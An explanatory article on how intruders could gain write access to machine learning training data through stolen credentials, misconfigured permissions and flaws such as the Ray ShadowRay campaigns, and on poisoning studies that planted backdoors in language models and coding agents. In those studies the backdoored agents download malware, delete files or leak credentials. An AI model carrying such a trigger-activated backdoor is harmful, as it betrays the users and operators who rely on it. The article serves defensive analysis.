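# Unauthorised write access to machine learning training data through network intrusion and software flaws

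## What is a training data store, and who can write to it?

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples that engineers gather, such as text, images or records of past decisions. A training program adjusts the model until its outputs fit these examples. A training data store is any system that holds data for training models, such as a cloud storage service, a disk that many machines share, a database or a website that hosts datasets. Write access to a store is the ability to add, change, relabel or delete its records.

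Every training data store needs authorised writers to add data. An outsider can also gain write access through a break-in, a leaked key, a misconfigured permission or a software flaw. The outsider can then change records so that a model trained on them behaves as the outsider wants, which security researchers call data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger.

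*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, starts from the premise that whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the model's logic. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid at Intel, makes the weaker claim that a person who can make any change to a training dataset can influence the model. The weaker claim is safer because an intruder may control the records without controlling the rest of the training process.

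### The path of a record

A hypothetical company sells household appliances and answers customers through a support chatbot. Every month it retrains the chatbot on recent conversations, which pass through four data stores before training.

A customer tells a company's chatbot that a new dishwasher leaks. The chat application saves the exchange in a ticket database, along with the customer's rating of the answer. Each night, processing workers (machines or containers that open incoming files and convert them for later use) copy the day's tickets to a shared file system, where the raw exports accumulate. The workers then remove names, addresses and duplicates and send the cleaned conversations to a private repository on a dataset hosting site, where a labelling contractor marks each answer as helpful or unhelpful. At the end of the month, the workers merge the labelled conversations into the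 curated snapshot, a fixed, dated copy of the dataset that the company can restore later. The snapshot is in object storage, a cloud service that keeps files in named buckets. The training machines read the snapshot and produce the next version of the chatbot. This chain of systems is called the data pipeline.

Large developers run the same kind of chain with far more machines. *cedar* (2024), a paper on making such pipelines faster, divides the work into two stages. Offline jobs run before training and save datasets on anything from a training machine's own disk to a distributed data lake. Online workers do the last conversions during training. *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (2021) describes a separate service at Meta whose online workers read raw data from storage, convert it and send it to the training machines. *tf.data service*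 (2022) describes Google's counterpart, in which a dispatcher assigns each worker the source data to read from a distributed file system or object storage. According to *cedar*, a training job at Google commonly uses 2 to 32 of these workers and sometimes as many as 5,000. A recommendation model at Meta can need dozens for every training machine.

Conversion is slow. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026), storage running alone with 24 workers could deliver data about 30 times faster than the full training pipeline consumed it for an image model, 132 times faster for medical scans and 203 times faster for speech. Reading from storage took at most 7% of the time for each batch, while preprocessing cut the throughput that remained after decoding by 52 to 95%. Operators who want more speed therefore tend to add workers, and if those workers are separate machines, each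 needs some access to the store.

The access a worker needs depends on its place in the chain. An offline worker needs write access because its job is to save a new version of the data, while an online worker and the training machine it feeds need only read access. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that training normally requires only read access, and that changes made to samples during training, such as random cropping, are temporary and never saved to the store. They make a similar point about validation, the step that checks a dataset for gaps and bias. A validation program loads the data without saving it back, so an intruder who controls only that program cannot alter the stored records, though false validation results could still lead the company to change the dataset. By contrast, collection, selection, preprocessing and transformation are all meant to modify data, and an intruder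 in any one of them can typically affect any property of the records that pass through.

Developers of large language models usually mix their sources in fixed proportions, a setting that belongs to no single store. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who can edit those proportions can give one source more weight in training without changing any of its records.

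### Direct access and indirect influence

The customer with the leaking dishwasher added a record to the training data without having access to any store, because the chat application wrote it. A dishonest customer could use the same route by opening many accounts and praising bad answers. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, lists fake product reviews among the ways to poison a model. Someone could do the equivalent on the open web by publishing misleading pages and waiting for a crawler to collect them. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that some artists and writers do this to discourage developers from training on their work.

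All of this is indirect influence. The outsider supplies material, but somebody else's program determines whether it is collected, filtered, labelled or discarded. The outsider cannot delete other people's records or correct a wrong label. Direct write access removes those obstacles. An intruder who can write to the company's bucket can replace the curated snapshot after every filter has run and the contractor has finished. The company will not check the records again unless it has built a later step to do so. The Coalition for Secure AI says of storage in general that if access controls fail, an adversary can bypass the application's protections and overwrite the data. Unauthorised write access is a problem of intrusion and permissions, so it calls for different defences from indirect influence, which is a problem of choosing sources.

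Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort an attacker's power over data more finely, into four grades. The strongest is the power to make arbitrary changes, which an intruder in the snapshot bucket could do. The second is the power to make limited changes, either to a subset of the data or only in ways that will pass unnoticed. A stolen contractor's account would give this much, since it reaches only the labels. The third is the power to influence a dataset through something related, such as the validation results engineers use to decide what to add next. The fourth is the power to contribute, which means adding data without being able to read the existing data. The researchers call this grade uniquely common in AI, and devastating, because some poisoning attacks need nothing more. In their example, a dataset draws on two sources and an attacker controls one of them. Inspectors check that source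 by hand, so the attacker can make only limited changes to it. The attacker cannot see the other source, but can still contribute to the whole dataset.

These grades do not exactly match the split between direct and indirect. The dishonest customer and a thief with a stolen upload link both contribute, but the thief does so directly, because the file goes into the store without anyone collecting it, while the customer does so indirectly.

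Two cases fall near the border between direct write access and indirect influence. Some image datasets, such as LAION-400M, contain web addresses instead of pictures, so whoever later controls an address controls what a training machine downloads from it. This is indirect influence, because the list in the store stays the same. The second case is a break-in at a data supplier, which gives direct write access before the data reaches the buyer, because the supplier's system is itself a training data store. OWASP counts changes made at the supplier and in transit to the store, as well as changes in storage. Under the NSA guidance, an organisation that acquires data must protect it against insiders and network intruders from the moment of ingestion.

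### How a store accepts or refuses a write

Most stores require a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system. The next step depends on the kind of store.

Object storage mainly controls access through identities and policies. Amazon's S3 is a typical case. According to AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request*, S3 first gathers every policy relevant to the request. It then checks whether the requester's own account has granted permission for the operation, and whether the bucket's owner permits it or has explicitly denied it. For a request about a single file, S3 also checks the file owner's policies. A requester from another company's account therefore needs permission from both that account and the bucket's owner. Who can write to a bucket thus depends on several policies, which different people may maintain.

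The same services also accept uploads through signed links. Someone with credentials creates a web address that carries its own authorisation, and anyone who has the address can upload a file without an account. The link grants no more access than its creator has, and it expires, after at most seven days if it was made with Amazon's command-line or programming tools. According to AWS's *Uploading objects with presigned URLs*, if the bucket already contains a file with the name given in the link, the upload replaces it.

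Microsoft's version is the shared access signature (SAS). Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* explains that the link contains all the information that authorises the request, for a set period and a set list of permissions. For one common type, Microsoft's *Create a service SAS for a blob with .NET* specifies that the creator must either hold the storage account's master key or have permission to list the account's keys. Permission to list keys can therefore lead to write access, because a person who can obtain the key can sign a link that allows writing. Microsoft now recommends that customers disallow authorisation by account key.

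An older practice in shared file systems is to trust a machine based on its place on the network. NFS, a long-established protocol for using another machine's disk, traditionally relied on what Oracle's *WebNFS Developer's Guide* calls "trusted host" security, in which the server keeps a list of client machines and accepts what each one reports about the user making the request. A working draft from the IETF (2026), the body that maintains internet standards, says that earlier specifications obscured the significant security problems with this style of authentication by presenting it as merely "optional".

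Lustre, a file system for large computing clusters, is designed around similar assumptions. Degremont (2023) explained in a conference talk that, by default, Lustre does not validate client machines, and its servers accept the user and group numbers that a client sends. Anyone who gains administrator rights on one client can reach all the data. Buisson (2023) said that when authentication is off, a machine needs only a few things to join the file system, including a connection to the cluster's internal network. Both speakers recommended Kerberos, a system in which machines and users each prove their identity to a separate server. Buisson also described a lighter option, a shared key that authenticates machines but not the people using them.

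Databases usually require an account and then check which tables that account may change. Dataset hosting sites usually let only members of a repository write to it, and let a program act for a member by presenting a token. Here too, whoever holds the credential gets its write access.

### Ten identities, seven writers

Seven identities can write to the chatbot company's stores, and five of them can write to the curated snapshot. Three more identities can only read. The company's data team believes that only four can write to the stores and that two of those can write to the snapshot.

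| Identity | Can write to | Can change the snapshot | Did the team count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | File system, dataset site, bucket | Yes | Yes |
| Processing workers' account | File system, dataset site, bucket | Yes | Yes |
| Chat application's account | Ticket database | No | Yes |
| Labelling contractor | Dataset site | No | Yes |
| Cloud administrator | Database, file system, bucket | Yes | No, because the administrator never handles data |
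| Training job's account | Bucket | Yes | No, because training only needs to read |
| Backup service | Database, bucket | Yes | No, because nobody thought of restoring as writing |
| Model engineer, analyst, quality dashboard | Nothing | No | Counted correctly as readers |

Half of the ten are programs. A program usually acts through a service account, which is an identity that belongs to software. Google Cloud warns customers that as these accounts multiply, they may lose track of what each one is for. Google also creates default service accounts when a customer turns on certain services, and depending on the customer's settings, these may automatically receive the very broad Editor role. Google Cloud blocks this automatic grant by default in organisations created after 3 May 2024. The training job in the table runs under an account of this kind in an older organisation. Its access is the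 result of a misconfiguration, meaning a setting that grants more access than its owner intended, without any flaw in the software.

The backup service was missing from the list because it uses a "service agent", a service account that Google creates and manages outside the customer's projects so that its services can act on the customer's behalf. Google Cloud's main permissions page hides service agents by default, even when they hold a role on a customer's project. A team that reads the whole page can therefore still miss an account that can write to the training data.

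Seven is a minimum, because the table covers only the permissions that each identity holds in its own name. Google's system also allows impersonation, in which one identity borrows the permissions of a service account. If the company lets the model engineer impersonate the workers' account to test a job, the engineer becomes an eighth writer. Anyone with a current signed upload link can also write, and if the shared file system trusts machines by their position on the network, so can every machine on its list.

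An outsider needs to control only one of these identities. They might steal its credential or exploit a flaw in the program that uses it, often a flaw that already has a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. They might also start on an unrelated machine, such as an office laptop, and work across the network towards a machine that can write to the store, a process defenders call lateral movement.

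The usual way to shorten a long list of writers is least privilege, the rule that each identity gets only the access its task needs. Under this rule, the company would remove the training job's write access to the snapshot, because training never needed it. The administrator and the backup service are harder to remove, because somebody has to be able to restore a damaged snapshot.

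## What can an intruder gain by changing the data?

An intruder who changes training data may want to make the model worse at everything, make it wrong about something in particular, or make it misbehave only when it receives a chosen signal. Security researchers call these aims general degradation, targeted errors and backdoors. At the appliance company, an intruder could add nonsense to the snapshot to make the chatbot answer everyone badly, or relabel the conversations about one dishwasher to teach the chatbot to deny a known fault. The intruder could also plant conversations in which an odd phrase always leads to a full refund, then type that phrase once the new chatbot goes live.

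Owners notice a general drop in model quality most easily, because ordinary tests measure it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this kind of damage. Its experiments add gibberish, or text that switches from English to French, to a corpus of web pages and measure how well models trained on it predict clean text.

Targeted errors are harder to spot because the model still does well on most tests. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted comments favouring one entity over another in public discussions, then counted how often the trained model preferred that entity. Without poison, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), preferred it 55.3% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens (the words and word fragments a language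 model reads).

A backdoor barely changes a model's ordinary behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens it to a learned conditional instruction. Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour. They also measure the false-trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce it. An attacker wants this rate near zero because people soon notice a backdoor that activates at random.

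### How altered records become altered behaviour

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a record. The training program computes the error of each prediction, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It does this whether the record is true or false, so if the contractor's label marks a bad answer as helpful, the program moves the model towards that answer.

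The program tries to minimise the average loss over all the records, so in a dataset of N records each one has a weight of 1/N. Adding clean records therefore makes targeted errors harder to cause, because clean conversations about the dishwasher contradict the altered ones. But if a rare trigger phrase appears only in poisoned records, no clean record shows the model what should follow it, however large the dataset grows. The number of poisoned records could then matter more than their share of the total.

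### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this idea up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size, which meant about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. This made 24 configurations, each run three times, for a total of 72 models.

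The planted behaviour was a harmless stand-in for an attack. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when it read the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for predictable text and high for random text. The output was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by more than 50.

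The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show that the gibberish first appeared between about 45% and 75% of the way through training with 250 documents. It appeared earlier with 500, and at nearly the same point for all four model sizes.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the attack worked on both. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution.

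They found the same pattern in two further settings. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, whether those samples made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference to the attack's success.

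The fine-tuning result concerns a harmful behaviour, but it does not show whether 250 documents in the initial training data could produce one. Souly and colleagues tested only gibberish and language switching at that stage, and they did not check whether either would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the result makes poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

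### Harmful actions need more poison

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned data could plant a harmful behaviour that survives later training. In pretraining, the initial stage on a broad corpus, they trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Clean post-training then taught each model to follow instructions and use tools, producing an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

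The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command, reasoning that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. When the trigger was a kind of ordinary text found in the user's own request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When it was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model and 2.1% for the smallest. On ordinary command-line requests the poisoned models never produced the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

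Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, using the rare string and the largest model. The success rate fell to 1.4%, from 20% in the matching run at the full dose. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. The comparison is rough, because the 1.4% comes from a single training run and the two studies differ in their models, triggers and tests, but it is still a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor.

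An intruder can alter an agent's behaviour more directly by changing its post-training data. In November 2026, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run malicious code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by a team from Microsoft and Northeastern University, measured such an attack. The team fine-tuned models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 solved coding tasks, with poisoned examples added. Depending on the version, the resulting agent would delete the user's files, leak every command the user typed or open the machine to remote control.

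On tasks like those in the training data, the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time at both of the main doses. The agents' behaviour in five open-source software projects that they had not seen in training depended much more on the dose:

| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Poison's share of the final dataset | Success in unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Up to about 8% | 0% |
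| 25 | About 17% | 33 to 63% |
| 50 | 25% | 84 to 95% |

The shares in the middle column are lower than the doses because the researchers also added more clean examples. A dose of ten per hundred is about 240 poisoned examples, close to the number that was enough to produce gibberish. Syros and colleagues tested only one behaviour at that dose, and the poisoning had no effect outside familiar tasks. False triggers occurred in only one of the twelve conditions, where they averaged 5%.

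The attacker in this experiment also had more power than write access alone would give. In the scenario, the attacker trains a model and then publishes it, and so controls the training method as well as the data. The poisoned fine-tuning made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for solving them, to bring the score back up to 40.9%. The backdoor survived this training, and its success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. An intruder who can only edit records could not run this extra training, and would have to rely on the owner's later training to restore the scores before anyone investigated the drop.

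### What write access adds to an outsider's influence

Outsiders can already place a lot of material in some datasets without breaking into anything. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, the list of image addresses described earlier, for about $60. That is about 40,000 images. But outsiders can't be certain that a particular dataset will include their material. Anthropic argues that this uncertainty, more than the number of documents, has been the main limit on attackers. An intruder with write access to the right store no longer faces that limit.

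An intruder with write access can also change data that the public cannot influence. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as usually private and carefully chosen, and note that earlier attacks on post-training assume access that someone publishing web pages does not have. These datasets can be small, so a few hundred records may make up a large share. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which 100 poisoned instruction records were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative.

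The threat model that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues published in 2025 helps to separate these advantages. It is "asset-centric", meaning that defenders start with the things an attacker might want to control, such as the dataset, the model's parameters or the validation results, and work out what each weakness in their systems would let an attacker do to them. A dataset has several parts, including raw data, labels, and metadata such as sources and dates. An attacker who controls one part usually has weaker control over the whole dataset, just as an attacker who controls the dataset can only influence the model.

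Direct access lets an outsider choose the labels, which a dishonest customer with only indirect influence cannot do. An intruder with the contractor's account controls the labels for every conversation, including thousands that honest customers wrote. Changing only the labels leaves the text genuine, so a filter that looks for suspicious text would find nothing.

An intruder who can delete records could remove every complaint about a leaking dishwasher, leaving the next chatbot with no examples of the fault to learn from. Deletion could also make poisoned records more effective by removing the honest records that contradict them. Souly, Hu, Syros and their respective colleagues all added poisoned records to clean ones, so their results do not measure the effect of deletion.

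An intruder who can write to the store can often read it too. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list four levels of read access, from inspecting a whole asset to observing only when somebody uses it. They regard validation results as especially valuable to an attacker because these reveal the model's weak points. Reading the curated data would also show an intruder what kinds of records pass the company's filters, which an outsider can only guess.

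The stage at which an intruder changes the data affects who might catch the change and how long it lasts. A false conversation added to the ticket database, where collection begins, has to get past the cleaning program and the contractor. If it does, it can reappear in every later snapshot that draws on the same tickets. A change to the finished snapshot avoids those checks, but it disappears if the company builds next month's snapshot from the original tickets. An intruder on the training machine could alter records in memory while the program uses them. The machine does not save such changes, so they would affect one training run and leave the stored records unchanged.

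An intruder can also choose when to change the data. An outsider who publishes a misleading page has to wait for a crawler to collect it, but an intruder can edit the snapshot an hour before training and restore the original the next day. The company would then no longer have the altered records its model was trained on, which would make it harder to find the changes later.

### What stands in the intruder's way

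Later training may weaken the effect of poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on only clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured a much sharper drop in coding agents. Their backdoored models initially sent a user's secret credentials to an attacker on every triggered test. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate from 100% to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion model and 7% for the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning then changed these rates by no more than one percentage point. An attacker who specially prepared the 7-billion model before handing it over could keep the rate at 76%, but this again requires control of the model itself.

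Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived much better. Their strongest backdoor barely showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format users write in. It appeared during clean fine-tuning, at 92.0%, and was at 92.7% after the last stage. A company that tested the model only after pretraining could therefore have missed it.

The evidence on model size also conflicts. Hu and colleagues' backdoors grew stronger in larger models, but in the propaganda experiments larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. The model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. One possible reason is that the propaganda changed a general preference, which clean conversations can counteract, while a backdoor depends on a trigger that those conversations may never contain. Neither group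 trained a model above 4 billion parameters, so extending either trend to the largest models would be unwise.

These obstacles depend on the training stage at which the altered records enter. The effect of poisoned pretraining data has to survive every later stage, but no training follows the final stage to weaken the effect of poison added there. This is a reason to guard small post-training datasets at least as carefully as enormous collections of web text.

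Data refreshes limit the damage in a similar way. The appliance company retrains its chatbot every month, so a single change to one snapshot may affect only one version if the company starts from a clean model each time. If it continues training last month's chatbot, the altered behaviour can carry over even after the altered records are gone. An intruder who wants a lasting effect must either keep access to the store or change the data at its source, and staying in the network for months gives defenders more chances to notice.

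The intruder may also not know which records the company will use. Developers discard duplicates, mix sources in fixed proportions and often train on only part of what they hold. If a company samples one record in twenty from a store, 250 planted documents become about 12 in training, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the 2025 study. The intruder could compensate by planting more documents, but that would make the change easier to see. An intruder who can write to the final snapshot, rather than only to a store of raw exports, avoids most of this uncertainty.

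An intruder with access only to the data usually cannot test the result. Researchers can train a model, measure the backdoor and try again with a different dose, as Syros and colleagues did. The intruder has to wait for the company to train and release a model, and must then get the trigger into the model's input. That is easy with a public chatbot, where anyone can type the phrase, but much harder with a model that reads only a company's internal records. Even if the method works, real attackers may not think it worth the effort.

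## How does a network break-in reach the data?

The first machine an intruder reaches often holds no training data. Suppose an outsider sends the appliance company's analyst a link to a fake login page and collects the analyst's password. The analyst can read the conversations but cannot write to any store. However, the analyst's folder on a shared machine contains a key to the processing cluster, left over from an old project. The outsider uses the key to log in to a processing worker, where programs run under a service account that can write to the curated snapshot.

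An intruder reaches the data in four stages: they gain a foothold, search for further credentials, move laterally through the network, and use an identity that has write access to the data. Each stage depends on a weakness in the company's systems and leaves a trace that a defender could find.

| Stage | What lets the intruder continue | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | A service on the internet accepts commands without a login, or a stolen password works without a second proof of identity | A login from an unfamiliar place, or a job that nobody on the team submitted |
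| Further credentials | People and programs keep keys in readable files, settings or command histories | One account opening many files that contain secrets |
| Lateral movement | Machines accept connections from all their neighbours, and one key opens many of them | Connections between machines that had never exchanged data |
| Writing | The store accepts the credential from any machine at any hour | An entry in the store's access log, if the company records individual writes |

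The intruder's final trace is the hardest to recognise, because the log records an authorised account changing a file it is allowed to change. Only the hour, the machine or the size of the change might look odd. Earlier traces are elsewhere, such as in the login service and the workers' logs, and each can look harmless until somebody connects them.

An intruder can also skip stages by first taking over one of the company's processing workers. The workers can already write to the snapshot, so the intruder needs no further credentials or lateral movement. The processing cluster is therefore a much better starting point than an office laptop for someone who wants to change training data.

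### Why machine learning clusters are easy to cross

A machine learning cluster, a group of machines that share a workload, may have thousands of workers that all need the same data. The easiest way to run them is to give them one identity and let them connect freely. Ray, a widely used open-source framework that splits AI work among many machines, is an example of how this affects security.

Ray now offers token-based login. Its documentation describes the token as a secret shared by every machine and user in a cluster. The token does not expire, and Ray stores it as plain text by default. An intruder who copies it from one machine can use it across the whole cluster until somebody restarts the cluster with a new one. According to its security guidance, Ray also has no access controls between a cluster's developers. If the appliance company ran its workers on Ray, a model engineer who could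 submit jobs could therefore write to the snapshot through the workers' account, even though the company lists the engineer only as a reader.

Service accounts on these clusters often have very broad permissions. In 2024 Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, examined Ray clusters that intruders had taken over and found many running with root privileges, the highest level of control over a machine. On one, the program that managed Ray had administrator rights over Kubernetes, the system that starts and stops containers.

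The networks tend to be flat, meaning any machine can reach any other. A company can limit an intruder's movement by dividing its network into zones, but the machines inside a Ray cluster must stay connected because Ray's scheduler sends work to all of them.

Finally, many of the tools are designed on the assumption that everyone who can reach them is trustworthy. According to its documentation, as quoted by Oligo, Ray "expects to run in a safe network environment and to act upon trusted ...". Industry experts who spoke to Oligo did not know that Ray's dashboard included an interface for submitting jobs. Avi Lumelsky, a researcher at Oligo, told CyberScoop that many AI tools leave security to their users, and that developers are not used to such tools (*Open-source software's archenemy TeamPCP goes back further than anyone thought*).

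### The first ShadowRay campaign

A job on Ray can be any program. Until late 2025, open-source Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run code on the cluster. Three groups of security researchers reported this and four other flaws in 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed the other four but disputed that the missing login was a flaw. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2023-48022.

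Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that this was a design choice. Ray exists to run code that users send it, so Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and made the owner responsible for keeping untrusted machages away from it. The company feared that a built-in login would be a "facade of security" that encouraged owners to neglect their networks. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login later as an extra layer.

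Many owners did not block untrusted machines. In March 2024 Oligo disclosed a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which intruders had used the missing login to take over hundreds of clusters of machines. The oldest evidence dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw entered the public catalogue. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public reference on attackers' methods, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

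Oligo found passwords for live databases on these clusters, and on some machines the intruders could have modified the database. It also found keys for logging in to other machines, access to cloud accounts, and tokens that could add or replace models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Several of these credentials could have given the intruders write access to training data, depending on what each victim kept in those systems.

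Most of the activity that Oligo observed was cryptocurrency mining. The clusters contained graphics processors, which suit this work. Renting a machine from Amazon with the best of these processors could cost $858,480 a year. The intruders also copied files of scrambled passwords and opened connections that let them return.

Ray's job history recorded the intruders' commands, and some miners' command lines contained the username and password for the attacker's mining account. Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and responded to the campaign by releasing a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet.

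### ShadowRay 2.0

Attackers were still exploiting the same missing login in November 2025, when two Oligo researchers described a second campaign. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that the intruders again started by submitting jobs to exposed dashboards. When a job failed, they could read the error message in the job history and correct their next attempt.

The intruders then collected credentials. One job's settings contained a password with full control of a production database, and other machines held cloud credentials. The intruders needed no further flaw to move between machines, because they used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every working machine in the cluster. They also used captured clusters to search for new victims, so the campaign spread by itself.

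One server had a shared disk attached through NFS, a file-sharing protocol that traditionally grants a machine access based on its place on the network. The disk held 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. This is the closest either campaign came to a documented training data store. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not report whether the server could write to the disk or only read it.

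The intruders hid more carefully this time. They used only about 60% of a cluster's processing power, named their mining program after ordinary system services, and made Ray's dashboard show 0% use of graphics processors. But the job history still contained their commands. *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2026) reported that connections opened on 21 and 26 September 2025 stayed open until 2 November. Six weeks would have covered at least one of the appliance company's monthly retrainings.

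Neither campaign is known to have altered a dataset. Oligo documented cryptocurrency mining, credential theft and, in the second campaign, attacks that flooded other websites with traffic. It wrote in 2024 that the access could have let an attacker affect a model's accuracy or infect it during training. Its reports do not describe any comparison of stored records with older copies, so a change could have gone unnoticed. But these intruders had little reason to alter training data, because mining starts to pay within hours, while altered data has no effect until the owner trains a model on it.

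### Was the missing login a flaw?

Anyscale was right that a login does not replace a closed network. But its argument depended on owners reading and following the guidance, and the dispute made them less likely to hear about the danger. Many security scanners ignore CVEs marked as disputed, and in 2024 Google's database of open-source flaws did not list this one. The database now has an entry, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and still marks it as disputed.

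Lumelsky and Elbaz counted over 200,000 Ray servers on the open internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. Ray was designed to run inside controlled networks, and even a small fraction of 200,000 would be a lot of clusters running outside them.

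Because of a separate flaw, a closed network might not have been enough either. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an outsider could attack Ray through the web browser of a developer using Ray. The browser is already inside the trusted network, so a firewall that blocks strangers from the dashboard would not necessarily help. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*).

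Anyscale changed its approach in the same release. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, on the company's blog, Saglam (2025) acknowledged that anyone with network access to the dashboard could interact with the cluster, and announced the token login. The login was initially off by default, so owners had to switch it on themselves. A security firm obtained a new CVE for that default, but the public catalogue withdrew it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), it was withdrawn because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and the new entry conflicted with the older one.

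Ray is now adding a login in stages. According to its guide to version 2.59, the login is on by default for clusters on a single machine, but a larger cluster can still start without one if its owner has not created a token. Version 2.61 turns the login on by default for every cluster. Owners can still turn it off, and clusters on old versions are as open as they were in 2023.

### How many AI services are open to the internet?

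In September 2026 Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private internet connections, counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are network addresses where an AI program accepts requests from the internet. Only 2% of them, or about 735, had HTTP authentication, which requires a credential before the server answers a web request (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*).

An endpoint without this gate may still require a password or key in some other way, or it may be a honeypot or an abandoned test. Exposure also does not prove that anyone has broken in, or that the machine can reach training data.

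Such counts depend heavily on what they include. Censys, a company that scans the whole public internet, found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, more than seven times Mysterium's figure and 63% more than in October 2025. Censys warns that exposure alone does not mean a system is vulnerable or compromised (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*).

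The security company Intruder tested access more directly by sending the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own machines. Of these, 31% answered without requiring a login. This is far below the 98% of endpoints that lacked access control in Mysterium's count, but the two samples differ, so the comparison is rough. Ollama servers run finished models, and being able to query a model does not by itself give a stranger access to its training data.

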